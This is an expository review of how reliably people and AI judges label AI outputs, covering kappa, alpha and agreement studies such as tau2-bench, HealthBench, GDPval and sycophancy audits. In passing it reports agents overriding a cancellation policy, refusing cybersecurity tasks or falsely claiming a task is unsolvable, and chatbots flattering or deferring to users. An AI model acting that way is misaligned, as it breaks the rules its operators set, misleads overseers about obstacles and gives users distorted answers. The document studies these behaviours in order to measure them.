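Discussion raised agreement among the raters of agent failures from 0.24 to 0.92, but it doesn't always work. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied AI agents that serve simulated customers in tau2-bench, a public test with an airline and a shop. Each business has a written policy. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the policy doesn't allow it.

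Two raters separately answered three questions about each of 120 episodes. They agreed most often on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, with raw agreement of 84% and a kappa of 0.69. They agreed less often on whether it had changed the database when, and only when, it should have, with raw agreement of 75% and a kappa of 0.48. They agreed least often on whether it had complied with the policy, with raw agreement of 65%.

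The raters then met, as Im had planned for such a case, and agreed on a narrower rule for policy compliance. An agent would count as compliant if the final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them. Each rater then judged all the episodes again alone. Raw agreement rose to 0.74, but kappa stayed at 0.31.

Kappa stayed the same because both raters called more episodes compliant in the second round, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Im's second-round figures imply an expected agreement of about 0.63, as would occur if each rater called about three-quarters of the episodes compliant. The table uses illustrative counts to show how this could leave kappa unchanged, assuming that each rater called half the episodes compliant in the first round.

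| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Both say compliant | 39 | 75 |
| Only one says compliant | 42 | 31 |
| Both say not compliant | 39 | 14 |
| Observed agreement | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first round of this example, at least one rater saw a violation in 81 episodes, and both saw one in 39 of those, or 48%. In the second round, the figures were 45 and 14, or 31%. The raters agreed more often overall because they flagged fewer episodes, but they agreed less often about the episodes that at least one of them flagged. Someone using the labels to find violations would be no better off and might be worse off.

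The new rule also changed what the label meant. An agent that wrongly promises a refund and then takes it back has broken the policy, but it counts as compliant under the new rule. That may be the label the company wants. If not, raters agreed more because they were answering an easier question.

Im's raters had less freedom than the three who classified agent failures, who could redraw a category until they agreed on it. Im was testing how well evaluators detect policy violations, so couldn't replace the question with an easier one. Judging compliance also means interpreting a policy document and deciding what the agent should have done at each step. Im suggests splitting the policy into separate clauses that someone could check against particular events in the record, and marking the clauses that remain open to interpretation.

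The two raters settled their remaining disagreements by adjudication, which affected at least one of the three labels in 62 of the 120 episodes. Im kept the original labels and tested whether adjudication had changed the study's results. Leaving out every adjudicated label did not change the ranking of four automatic scoring methods on handling the request, on changing the database or overall, but it did change their ranking on policy compliance. Im therefore declined to say which method judged compliance best. None of the four did better on compliance than a rule that marks every episode compliant, but the labels are too uncertain to tell whether the methods or the reference labels were poor.

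Some of the other labels had outside evidence to compare them with. The benchmark stores the state that the database should be in after each task, and a program can compare it with the actual state. This comparison matched the final human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 82% of episodes. The labels should still be treated with some caution, because the raters were Im and a colleague from the same company. The colleague had no part in designing the study, but people who work on AI products together may share assumptions about what good service looks like.

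### How many raters, and what to hide from them

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives practical advice on choosing raters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations wrote the guide. It discusses scanners (programs or AI judges that search logs for some feature) and how to obtain human labels for testing them.

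They recommend more raters for subjective features than for objective ones. A program can often measure an objective feature directly, such as how many messages a log contains or whether a tool call succeeded. If a person has to label it, one careful rater is enough, though a second can catch lapses of attention. Subjective features, such as harmfulness, quality or tone, need several raters because people often disagree and have biases. The researchers should measure how much the raters agree, combine their labels by a majority vote or a statistical model, and study the disagreements for signs that a category is ambiguous.

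Dubois and colleagues also say that raters should ideally not know what the scanner decided. Suppose a rater is sure about 70% of transcripts and unsure about the rest. Without seeing the scanner's labels, the rater would match them on 90% of the clear transcripts and half of the unclear ones, which is 78% overall. A rater who sees the labels and accepts them whenever unsure would match 93%. The scanner hasn't improved, and the extra 15 points come from the unclear cases, where an independent opinion would have been most useful. The researchers who checked Buckley's names for fossil shells had the same difficulty.

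Raters also shouldn't know what result the researcher expects. Suppose two agents each clearly refuse 10 tasks out of 100 and behave ambiguously on another 10. A rater who expects the newer agent to refuse less might count the ambiguous cases as refusals only for the older agent, and so report refusal rates of 20% and 10% for agents that didn't differ. Im guarded against both problems by not showing raters the model's identity, the safeguards in use or any automatic verdict.

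Raters also need to see transcripts that the scanner didn't flag. If they see only the flagged ones, they can count false alarms but can't find what the scanner missed.

This advice is hard to apply because it requires knowing in advance which features are objective. In the guide's example, agents attempting cybersecurity challenges sometimes refused to continue. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so the researchers wrote definitions of four levels of refusal for an AI judge. A single researcher labelled the test transcripts, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective. The judge chose the same level as that researcher 99% of the time.

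While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up, claiming that a challenge was unsolvable or that the software environment was broken. They widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include these cases. But an agent might say this because it doesn't want to do the task, because it has tried everything it can, or because the environment really is broken, and reasonable people could disagree about which of these are refusals. The 99% figure shows that the judge's labels matched one researcher's. If a second rater had labelled even fifty of the transcripts without seeing the first set of labels, the researchers could have checked whether someone else drew the line in the same place.

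## Rating AI answers for quality and harm

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, OpenAI paid contractors to rank several answers to the same prompt. The model learned to write answers like the ones they ranked highly. Two contractors comparing the same two answers preferred the same one about 73% of the time. In a second group, whose rankings OpenAI didn't use for training, the rate was about 77%. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement must have come from carelessness, but two contractors could also rank answers differently without either making a mistake, and an agreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement in the same way. For example, one person asking for advice about a breakup may want a plan and another may want sympathy, so contractors imagining different people could prefer different answers.

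### Physicians and a list of criteria

Developers later used raters with professional training and asked them narrower questions. For HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer met particular criteria, such as sending the user to emergency care when needed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and in 22.5% of cases the physicians disagreed.

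The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65%. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36.

HealthBench scores an automated grader with a measure called macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) also uses because it is less sensitive than raw agreement to lopsided labels. For two raters and the label "met", F1 is

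2 × (cases both call met) / (2 × (cases both call met) + cases where they differ)

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the matching one for "not met". At the rates above, two physicians would both say "met" in about 66% of cases and both say "not met" in about 12%. Their F1 would be 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", an average of 0.68. The model GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, so it predicts a physician's verdict about as well as another physician would. This is a modest standard, because two physicians would disagree in about 22% of cases. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used a sample of these physician verdicts to test graders.

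Borgohain and Mariathas found that several plausible causes explained little of the disagreement among physicians. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians did no better on cases in their own specialty, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had received. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement.

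The paper attributes the remaining 82% of the variation in verdicts to inconsistent judgement. That seems too high, because the remainder also includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. A kappa of 0.36 means two physicians share roughly 36% of the variation. If the criterion accounts for 16 of those percentage points, about 20 of the 82 points are differences between answers that both physicians recognised.

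For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question involved. These records made it possible to check whether doctors disagree most where medicine is unsettled, as one might expect.

| Uncertainty in the user's question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty that no further detail would remove | 13.4% |
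| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed no more when the medical evidence was unsettled, perhaps because they can agree that an answer should admit this. Agreement is harder when the user leaves out information. If a user writes only that their chest hurts after meals, one doctor may want the chatbot to ask about age and heart disease first, while another accepts a careful general answer. However, the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't seem to use the same criteria throughout, so vague questions may have come with criteria that were harder to judge.

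We can't tell how many of the disagreements came from slips, because no physician judged the same case twice. If every case had a right verdict and each physician independently missed it 13% of the time, two physicians would disagree on about 22.5% of cases. They would also disagree on 22.5% if nobody ever slipped, all physicians agreed on about 55% of cases, and the profession was evenly divided on the rest. The first explanation is plausible, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

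A third physician would at least show which verdict was more common. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used three senior Chinese physicians, who each judged every criterion without seeing the others' verdicts. The researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two. If those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

### Which piece of work is better

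For *GDPval*, OpenAI's other large test of 2025, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and had both a professional and several AI models do them. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the results by overall preference, without being told who had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

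Each grader's verdict counts as 1 for the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is

1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

so a grader who calls a tie gets half credit for matching a colleague who prefers one side. Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time by this measure. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

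Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader as within 5% of the experts, but their formula doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the grader looks closer than it is. If graders never called a tie and favoured each side equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. The experts beat that by 20.8 points and the automated grader by 15.7, about three-quarters as much. If graders used all three verdicts equally often, chance agreement would be about 56%, and the automated grader's margin would be two-thirds of the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues say that coefficients such as kappa and alpha are less suitable here because the verdicts have an order, but Krippendorff's alpha can take order into account.

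The experts had good reasons to differ, because they could consider style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and the models had different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A manager showing slides to a client might prefer the better-looking deck, while one who expects questions about the figures might prefer the more accurate one. But an expert who overlooked a wrong total made a mistake, and the 70.8% agreement rate doesn't distinguish such mistakes from differences in priorities.

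Agreement was highest for the weaker models, because experts could easily tell those models' work from a professional's and seldom preferred it. We should therefore expect agreement to fall as models improve, even if the experts are just as careful. A project manager could mistake this fall for carelessness among the raters.

Some agreement may also have come from graders recognising the author, since some OpenAI models used many dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders who both distrust AI could give an answer the same rating for that reason alone.

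How often raters agree depends on what they are asked. *MKA* (2026), a later benchmark, used GDPval's agreement formula, but its raters marked individual criteria as pass or fail instead of choosing the better piece of work. Human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the automated rater agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Such high agreement suggests the criteria left people almost nothing to judge. However, someone still had to choose and weight the criteria, and experts may disagree about those choices as much as GDPval's graders disagreed about the finished work.

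Graders agree much less when they have more discretion. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people graded answers to open-ended business cases using the same case and reference solution. Two human graders' scores fell within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a human and an automated grader.

More rater training might narrow such gaps, but it doesn't always close them. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), which uses people's conversations to rate their skill at resolving conflict and managing projects, reports kappas between 0.45 and 0.64 after expert raters went through several rounds of calibration.

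### An audit of flattery

No profession teaches people to detect flattery, so people who rate it lack the shared training that professional raters have. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 answers from Google's Gemini models to prompts that invited flattery or agreement, such as demands for praise of the user's intelligence. An AI judge did most of the scoring, and five people rated 73 of the answers as a check.

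Pairs of raters agreed much more on whether an answer was sycophantic (average kappa 0.58) than on how sycophantic it was on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.21). The second figure appears to be unweighted kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete mismatch, so the raters' scores may have been closer than it suggests.

The average kappa of 0.58 covers nine of the ten pairs of raters. In the tenth pair, one rater gave the same label to all 18 answers that both had rated, and Keough treats kappa as undefined. That is correct only if the other rater also gave every answer that label. If the other rater used both labels, kappa is zero, and the fair average is the 0.52 that Keough reports for all ten pairs.

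Keough discloses that he was one of the five raters, that three others were members of his family, and that the raters weren't blind to what he hoped to show. He therefore presents their ratings as a consistency check rather than as independent ground truth. He also withdrew an earlier kappa of 0.71, which seems to have come from three raters and 18 answers after he excluded a fourth rater who agreed with no one, an exclusion that would raise kappa on almost any material.

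A family may share a sense of what counts as flattery, so five strangers might well have agreed less. But Keough chose answers on which the AI judge's own votes varied, and these were probably harder to rate than average, which would lower agreement. We don't know which effect was larger.

The raters may also have been answering a different question from the AI judge. They scored each answer separately for sycophancy and for whether the model had refused the request. Their two scores were strongly correlated (0.71), while the AI judge's scores for the same answers were almost unrelated (0.07). Keough's raters apparently tended to treat refusing and not flattering as nearly the same thing, although a chatbot can refuse to help fake an invoice and still praise the user's ambition. Elsewhere in the paper, the yes-or-no verdict depends on whether the model refused, so part of the 0.58 may be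 agreement about refusals.

### One stated violation at a time

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for chatbots and asked raters whether an answer broke a particular requirement of it, rather than whether the answer was sycophantic. Two of the requirements cover most of what people mean by sycophancy. "Flattery tone" is praise the user didn't ask for, and "deference" is going along with the user's claims even when they are wrong or questionable.

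Six raters, working separately, labelled 90 answers, and each answer went to two raters. The two raters agreed on 88.9% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.76. A second study of 180 new answers gave a kappa of 0.73 and enough labels for a rough comparison between requirements. The table shows five of the nine requirements.

| Behaviour that the raters looked for | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking as a human, for example by using "we" for people in general | 95% | 0.90 |
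| Trying to prolong the conversation beyond what the user wanted | 95% | 0.90 |
| Flattery tone | 90% | 0.76 |
| Deference | 80% | 0.57 |
| Artificially human speech, such as fake hesitations | 75% | 0.47 |

Each row covers 20 answers, so the raters differed on two answers for flattery and four for deference. That gap could easily be due to chance. A real gap would also make sense, because raters can see unrequested praise in the text but need to know something about the subject to decide whether a user's claim is questionable.

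Keough's kappa of 0.58 and the 0.76 that Huang and colleagues report in *EUDAIMONIA* aren't comparable, because kappa depends on how often raters use each label. Huang and colleagues' results imply that raters used the less common label for about 36% of answers. In Keough's study, the combined human verdict was positive for nine of the 73 answers, or 12%. If two raters each flagged 12% of answers and had the same 88.9% raw agreement as the raters in *EUDAIMONIA*, their kappa would be about 0.49. The narrower question in *EUDAIMONIA* may therefore not have increased raw agreement.

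The *EUDAIMONIA* raters weren't independent of the researchers either, because they belonged to the same research group. The researchers had reworded the definitions until an AI judge's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement. Their colleagues may have shared that reading before seeing the definitions, while outside raters might not.

A clearer benefit of narrowing the question is that it shows where people disagree. Both raters of the candle answer might agree that it contains unrequested praise, since the woman asked about her plan and the chatbot complimented her courage, but disagree about whether it deferred to a questionable plan. Separate labels also distinguish habits that a single label would combine. Across the 26 models that Huang and colleagues tested, flattery and deference rates were only moderately correlated (0.58), so a developer who reduced one wouldn't necessarily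 reduce the other.

The two raters could agree about both requirements and still disagree about whether the chatbot served the woman well, because neither specifies how early or how firmly the chatbot should give a warning. The copy-editors who judged slop had much the same problem.

The narrower question also moves the hardest judgement from the raters to the people who wrote the code. Huang and colleagues consulted more than 30 psychologists, along with safety staff from AI companies and attorneys in court cases about chatbots. They acknowledge that the code contains "normative choices that not everyone shares" and that breaking a requirement isn't proof of harm. Two raters can agree that a chatbot wrote "we all get lonely sometimes" even if only one of them objects to it. Kappa measures their agreement that the sentence is there, so it can be high whether or not anyone objects.

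### Harm depends partly on who is asked

Raters draw on their own experience when they judge harm, and most projects recruit too few people to measure how this affects the ratings. The DICES dataset of 2023 was an early attempt to measure it. In one part of the dataset, more than a hundred people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the researchers recorded each rater's gender, age and ethnicity. Ratings of the same conversation varied with these characteristics, so the researchers published the distribution of votes, which others could break down by group, instead of only a single label for each conversation.

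Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a religion, and a project labels the joke by a majority vote of five raters. Among the available raters, 20% belong to that religion. Of those members, 80% find the joke harmful, compared with 25% of the other raters, so 36% of the whole pool would call it harmful.

| Who the five raters are | Chance of the label "harmful" |
|---|---|
| All members of the religion | 94% |
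| A random selection from the pool | 25% |
| All non-members | 10% |

Hiring more people from the same pool doesn't help, because extra raters reduce random error and the minority's view here isn't random. With 101 randomly chosen raters, the majority would almost certainly label the joke harmless, and the label would look more secure because so many people had voted on it.

When members of a religion rate a joke about it as more offensive than other raters do, the group averages don't show why. The members may recognise an old insult that the others have never heard, just as a few specialists can recognise a rare shell that most of their colleagues mislabel. In that case, the majority would change its mind if somebody explained the joke. Or everyone may understand the insult but disagree about how much offence is acceptable in a joke. The averages therefore don't establish that the minority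 is right or that both groups have equally good reasons.

### Noise, bad definitions and real differences

Many projects treat disagreement between raters as noise and settle it by vote. This works well when each answer has a right label and raters make random errors. It works poorly for a joke that different groups of raters judge differently, because the result then depends on which group has more members.

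Other researchers see persistent disagreement as a sign that the question is badly written. HealthBench offers some support for this, since physicians disagreed twice as often when the user's question lacked context. Clearer questions might reduce this disagreement, but making a definition clearer can also make it too narrow, like the one that reduced sycophancy to counting compliments.

A growing number of researchers want to keep raters' disagreement as information. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* that Cohen's kappa treats every difference as an error, when people may legitimately read the same message differently. They compared three collections of social media posts, each with three raters per post. Kappa between a rater and the consensus of the others averaged 0.84 in a Spanish collection, but 0.47 and 0.48 in two English ones.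 The proportion of hate speech was similar in all three (26% to 29%), so it can't explain the difference. The Spanish posts may have been easier to label, the definition of hate speech clearer, or the raters more alike.

Even these figures leave out some of the raters' doubt. In one English collection, raters could mark a post "unclear", and Piot and colleagues removed every post with that mark because they needed yes-or-no labels. The removed posts were probably among the most informative about disagreement.

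Piot and colleagues also used cross-rater reliability, which measures how well one group of raters reproduces another group's labels. They cite Prabhakaran and colleagues, who applied it to demographic groups and found different perspectives among them. A measure like this would have shown the gap between American and British psychiatrists.

Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping the whole distribution of votes would show whether a model had made a clear mistake or had agreed with a minority of physicians. Developers could also use the distribution to set different limits for different products. A joke that 30% of people find harmful might be unacceptable in a children's app but fine in a tool for comedy writers.

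But a distribution needs many votes. With two physicians, the only possible results are 0%, 50% and 100%. The distribution also includes raters' mistakes, so if raters miss the obvious label 13% of the time, a dangerous answer that everyone would condemn on reflection will look as if 13% of people approve of it. And the percentages describe whoever took part, so keeping them is only useful if we know something about those people.

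### Ambiguity and "reasonable pluralism"

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a method for telling which disagreements between raters should be resolved with a better definition and which should be kept. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges from experts' reasoning, starting with judges of how chatbots report the news.

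Senior experts first explain how they evaluate real answers, and the company turns their explanations into written standards. Other experts apply the standards separately and can give a reason for each label. A senior expert settles individual disagreements. If people keep disagreeing about a standard, the company assumes the wording is probably ambiguous and revises it. Sometimes experts understand the task and still disagree deeply, which the company calls "reasonable pluralism". It passes these cases to a larger group, which follows the same guidelines, and takes a majority vote if that group can't agree.

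The published tests were better designed than many. For the source labels, the two experts had not helped write the standards, a safeguard that the study of failures in AI agents lacked. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, such as a newspaper or a think tank, 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 for whether a non-neutral answer leaned left or right.

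The neutrality figure depends on some debatable rules. For example, if a user asks for an argument in favour of a higher minimum wage, an answer that argues only that side counts as neutral because it does what the user asked. An expert could find this use of "neutral" strange and still apply the rule correctly. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable people could define neutrality differently.

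Their distinction is worth making, but their procedure doesn't give a clear test for it. They review and refine a standard whenever alpha falls below 0.67. Real differences between experts lower alpha just as ambiguity does, so the company may keep rewriting a standard until it no longer covers the point on which experts differ. Cases accepted as reasonable pluralism still get a single label by majority vote, which looks the same in the final data as a unanimous one. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that their single labels hide ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to record it in future.

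### What the labels alone can show

A closer analysis of the labels can partly separate ambiguity from pluralism. Suppose ten raters label the same 100 answers and divide about evenly on 40 of them. If they are all unsure about those 40 and more or less guess, any two raters will match on about 20. If instead the same five raters always take one side and the other five always take the other, two raters from the same side will match on all 40 and two from opposite sides on none. The average match is similar in both cases, so an average kappa would hardly distinguish them, but comparing the raters pair by pair would reveal the two groups.

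This only works if the same people label many of the same answers. HealthBench's pairs of physicians and the two experts who tested the news standards are too few for it.

The labels alone don't show why raters split into camps. Five of ten raters might count any unrequested praise as sycophantic, while the other five count only undeserved praise. A clearer definition should remove that ambiguity. Alternatively, all ten might read the definition the same way, but five believe that someone who has already made a decision deserves encouragement. The two situations could produce identical tables of labels, in which case no statistic calculated from the table could distinguish them, however many raters or answers it included.

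The project team has to change something and collect labels again. The table shows what should happen to the split in the labels in each situation if the raters work separately both times.

| Cause of the split | Repeat without changes | Make the definition clearer | Supply a missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are guessing | Many people change their labels | May shrink | May shrink |
| Two readings of the definition | Stays the same | Shrinks | Stays the same |
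| Some raters know more | Stays the same | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| Different values | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Real disagreements between raters will be less clear-cut than this, and can have several causes at once. The clearer definition must also explain the word without deciding the disputed answer, which is difficult when raters disagree about values. Written reasons can help, and Forum AI collects them, but people are sometimes mistaken about why they chose a label.

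Concluding that two raters have different values also requires ruling out other explanations. The conclusion becomes more convincing as those explanations fail, but somebody could always have missed a fact or a second interpretation. Suppose the two raters of the candle answer agree on what "sycophantic" means, learn how long new candle businesses usually take to make money, and still disagree a month later. It would then be reasonable to record both labels. Asking a hundred more people would show how common each view is, which a developer might want to know, but it wouldn't show that either rater had made a mistake.

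## Using human labels to approve an AI judge

A developer whose chatbot gives millions of answers can't pay people to label them all, so most of the labels have to come from an AI judge. Developers usually approve a judge by having people label a sample of answers, running the judge on the same sample, and accepting it if it agrees with the people about as often as they agree with one another. OpenAI compared its automated graders with physicians and other professionals in roughly this way.

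An AI judge can easily seem as reliable as human raters when it is less accurate, if the developer compares the judge with the raters' majority vote but compares the raters with one another. Suppose five independent raters choose between two labels, and each is right 80% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of answers, but their majority vote is right on 94%. A judge that is right only 70% of the time will also match that vote on 68% of answers. This happens because the vote is more accurate than a single rater, which makes it easier for a competent judge to match.

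### Do the cited documents support the answer?

Many chatbots search for documents and cite them, but the documents don't always support the sentences that cite them. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could judge that support. They used answers from 45 systems at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams try their systems on the same questions. NIST, the US standards institute, supplied trained raters.

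For each sentence, a rater read the first passage cited and chose full, partial or no support. On 22 topics, the raters saw only the sentence and the passage. On another 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it.

| | Labelled from scratch | Edited GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Rater and GPT-4o gave the same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One step apart (for example, partial and none) | 36.6% | 20.4% |
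| Two steps apart (full and none) | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Thakur and colleagues call this good agreement. But they don't report how often two NIST raters agreed on the same sentences, so we can't tell whether 56% is poor for a judge or normal for the task.

The mismatches had little effect on the ranking of the 45 systems. On the from-scratch topics, GPT-4o and the raters put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order for how well their citations held up. As with the plankton counts and sea temperature, errors on single items largely cancelled out in the ranking, but they didn't in the overall score, because GPT-4o was more generous than the raters. With full support counted as 1 and partial support as a half, GPT-4o gave the average citation 0.64 and the raters gave it 0.53. A developer could reasonably use GPT-4o to choose the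 better of two systems, but not to tell the public how often a system's citations are sound.

Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 mismatches between GPT-4o and the NIST rater from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the mismatches from the first group of topics and with the NIST rater on 31%. For the second group, the figures were 52% and 37%.

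The new rater's kappas with the NIST raters were only −0.03 and 0.07, but they are weak evidence about the NIST raters in general, because the sample left out every sentence that the NIST rater and GPT-4o had labelled alike. Those sentences were probably easier. On them, a rater who agrees with either the NIST rater or GPT-4o agrees with both, so the new rater's preference for GPT-4o would be about nine percentage points over all the from-scratch sentences (20 points on the 44% where the labels differed).

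That is still a point in GPT-4o's favour, though one more person's opinion doesn't show that it was right. GPT-4o's label was the more generous of the two in 70% of the from-scratch mismatches. The new rater was generous too, and marked half of the 537 sentences as fully supported, whereas the NIST raters had marked 47% as unsupported. A generous rater would tend to agree with GPT-4o whether or not the generous labels were correct.

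### Correcting slips or copying the machine

Raters who saw GPT-4o's labels may have matched it more often because the labels helped them catch their own mistakes. Thakur and colleagues found that some NIST raters had marked "no support" when the middle or end of the passage plainly stated the claim. A rater who sees "full support" beside such a passage might look again and find the line they missed. In that case, the edited labels are better than those the rater or GPT-4o would have produced alone.

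The other explanation is anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards an answer they have already seen. One sentence in an answer about Taylor Swift said that as she matured she became "less naive and more discerning" in love. The cited passage quoted an unnamed source saying after a breakup that she was now "way less naive". The NIST rater chose no support, and GPT-4o chose partial support. Both labels are defensible, so a rater who had seen GPT-4o's label first might well have kept it.

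The pattern of mismatches fits anchoring slightly better. A rater who overlooks a line that fully supports the claim will usually choose "none" where GPT-4o's label is "full", which is a two-step mismatch. If seeing the label had mainly helped raters catch such slips, two-step mismatches should have become rarer, but they rose from 5.9% of sentences to 6.3%. All of the improvement came from fewer one-step mismatches, where raters were more likely to be unsure. This is weak evidence because the two groups of sentences came from different topics, and Thakur and colleagues had not set out to test for anchoring.

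A proper test would show raters the same sentences with or without a label, assigned at random, and make some of the displayed labels wrong on purpose. Researchers can know the right label if they write the sentences themselves, for instance by copying a claim from a passage and adding a detail that the passage doesn't contain. The table gives made-up results for each explanation.

| Raters who choose the label on display | Label hidden | Label shown, only slips corrected | Label shown, only anchoring |
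|---|---|---|---|
| When that label is right | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| When that label is wrong | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Both explanations predict the same rise when the machine is right, so the 72.1% figure can't show which one is correct. Telling them apart requires cases where the machine's label is wrong. Real raters would probably show both effects, and a developer would want to know which was larger.

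An easier precaution is to have raters record a label before they see the machine's, then let them change it if they can point to the line that changed their mind. This way the project keeps the label each rater chose independently and still catches careless mistakes.

Until someone has measured the anchoring, a developer shouldn't use edited labels to approve the model that supplied them, because the model may score well only because it influenced the raters. Edited labels are also unfair to rival judges. A second model that was as accurate as GPT-4o but made different mistakes would score lower, since only GPT-4o's mistakes could have swayed the raters.

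### Comparing the judge with each rater in turn

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid the unfair comparison with a majority vote by scoring the judge and a human rater against the same other people. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 answers, and the judge labels it too.
2. The researchers set one rater aside. For each answer, they count how many of the remaining raters match the judge and how many match the absent rater.
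3. Whichever has more matches wins that answer. A tie counts as a win for both.
4. A significance test checks whether the judge's share of wins is higher than the absent rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. The researchers repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and two of three raters mark the candle answer as sycophantic, and the third rater does not. If we set aside the third rater, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the judge wins. If we instead set aside one of the first two, that rater and the judge have given the same label, so they tie.

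The size of the allowance can decide whether a judge passes. If the judge beats a rater on 15 of 100 answers, loses on 17 and ties on 68, and ties count as wins for both, the judge's share of wins is 0.83 and the rater's is 0.85. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. At 0.15, the judge's share has to be significantly above 0.70, and it is. At 0.1, it has to be significantly above 0.75, and 100 answers are too few to show that. The same judge can therefore pass or fail on the same labels, depending on how the developer describes the raters. Experts get the largest allowance because their time costs the most, but projects often hire experts because mistakes would be serious, which is a reason for a smaller allowance.

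Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten collections of human labels. With a suitable prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was a task where raters choose the better of two conversations, which is very close to what developers most want judges to do. Results also varied widely within some tasks, which a single verdict could hide. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them judged well whether an answer was sensitive, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities.

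Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge can pass because the human raters are weak, and they want researchers to publish the raters' agreement alongside the result. They also prove that the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority's label. The test's deeper limit is therefore that a judge, like the fossil-shell classifier, gets full credit for repeating the majority's mistakes.

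### Taking a rater's place unnoticed

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) use a method inspired by Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then replace one person's labels with the model's and recalculate it. They do this for each person in turn, and repeat the whole procedure on a few hundred random resamples of the items to see how much alpha varies by chance. If replacing a person with the model hardly changes alpha, nobody could tell from the agreement figures that a machine had joined the group.

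He and colleagues need positive evidence that the difference is small, because an ordinary significance test on a small enough sample will find no significant difference even between a careful rater and random guessing. The model has to pass two tests, one ruling out that alpha falls by more than a set amount and the other ruling out that it rises by more than that amount. It passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a collection of judgements about political claims (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result leaves open whether the difference was small.

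Whether a rise in alpha should count against the model depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who wants to imitate the variety of human opinion should reject a model that makes the group more uniform. Someone who wants one good label per item might welcome the rise, since a more accurate rater would also raise agreement.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a new version of the alternative annotator test that works even when different people labelled different items. It checks only that agreement doesn't fall too far when the judge replaces a human. For each item in a random resample, it draws three human labels and swaps one for the judge's. The judge passes if, after allowing for sampling error, the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40. A 10% increase would be 0.04, so alpha must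 stay above 0.56.

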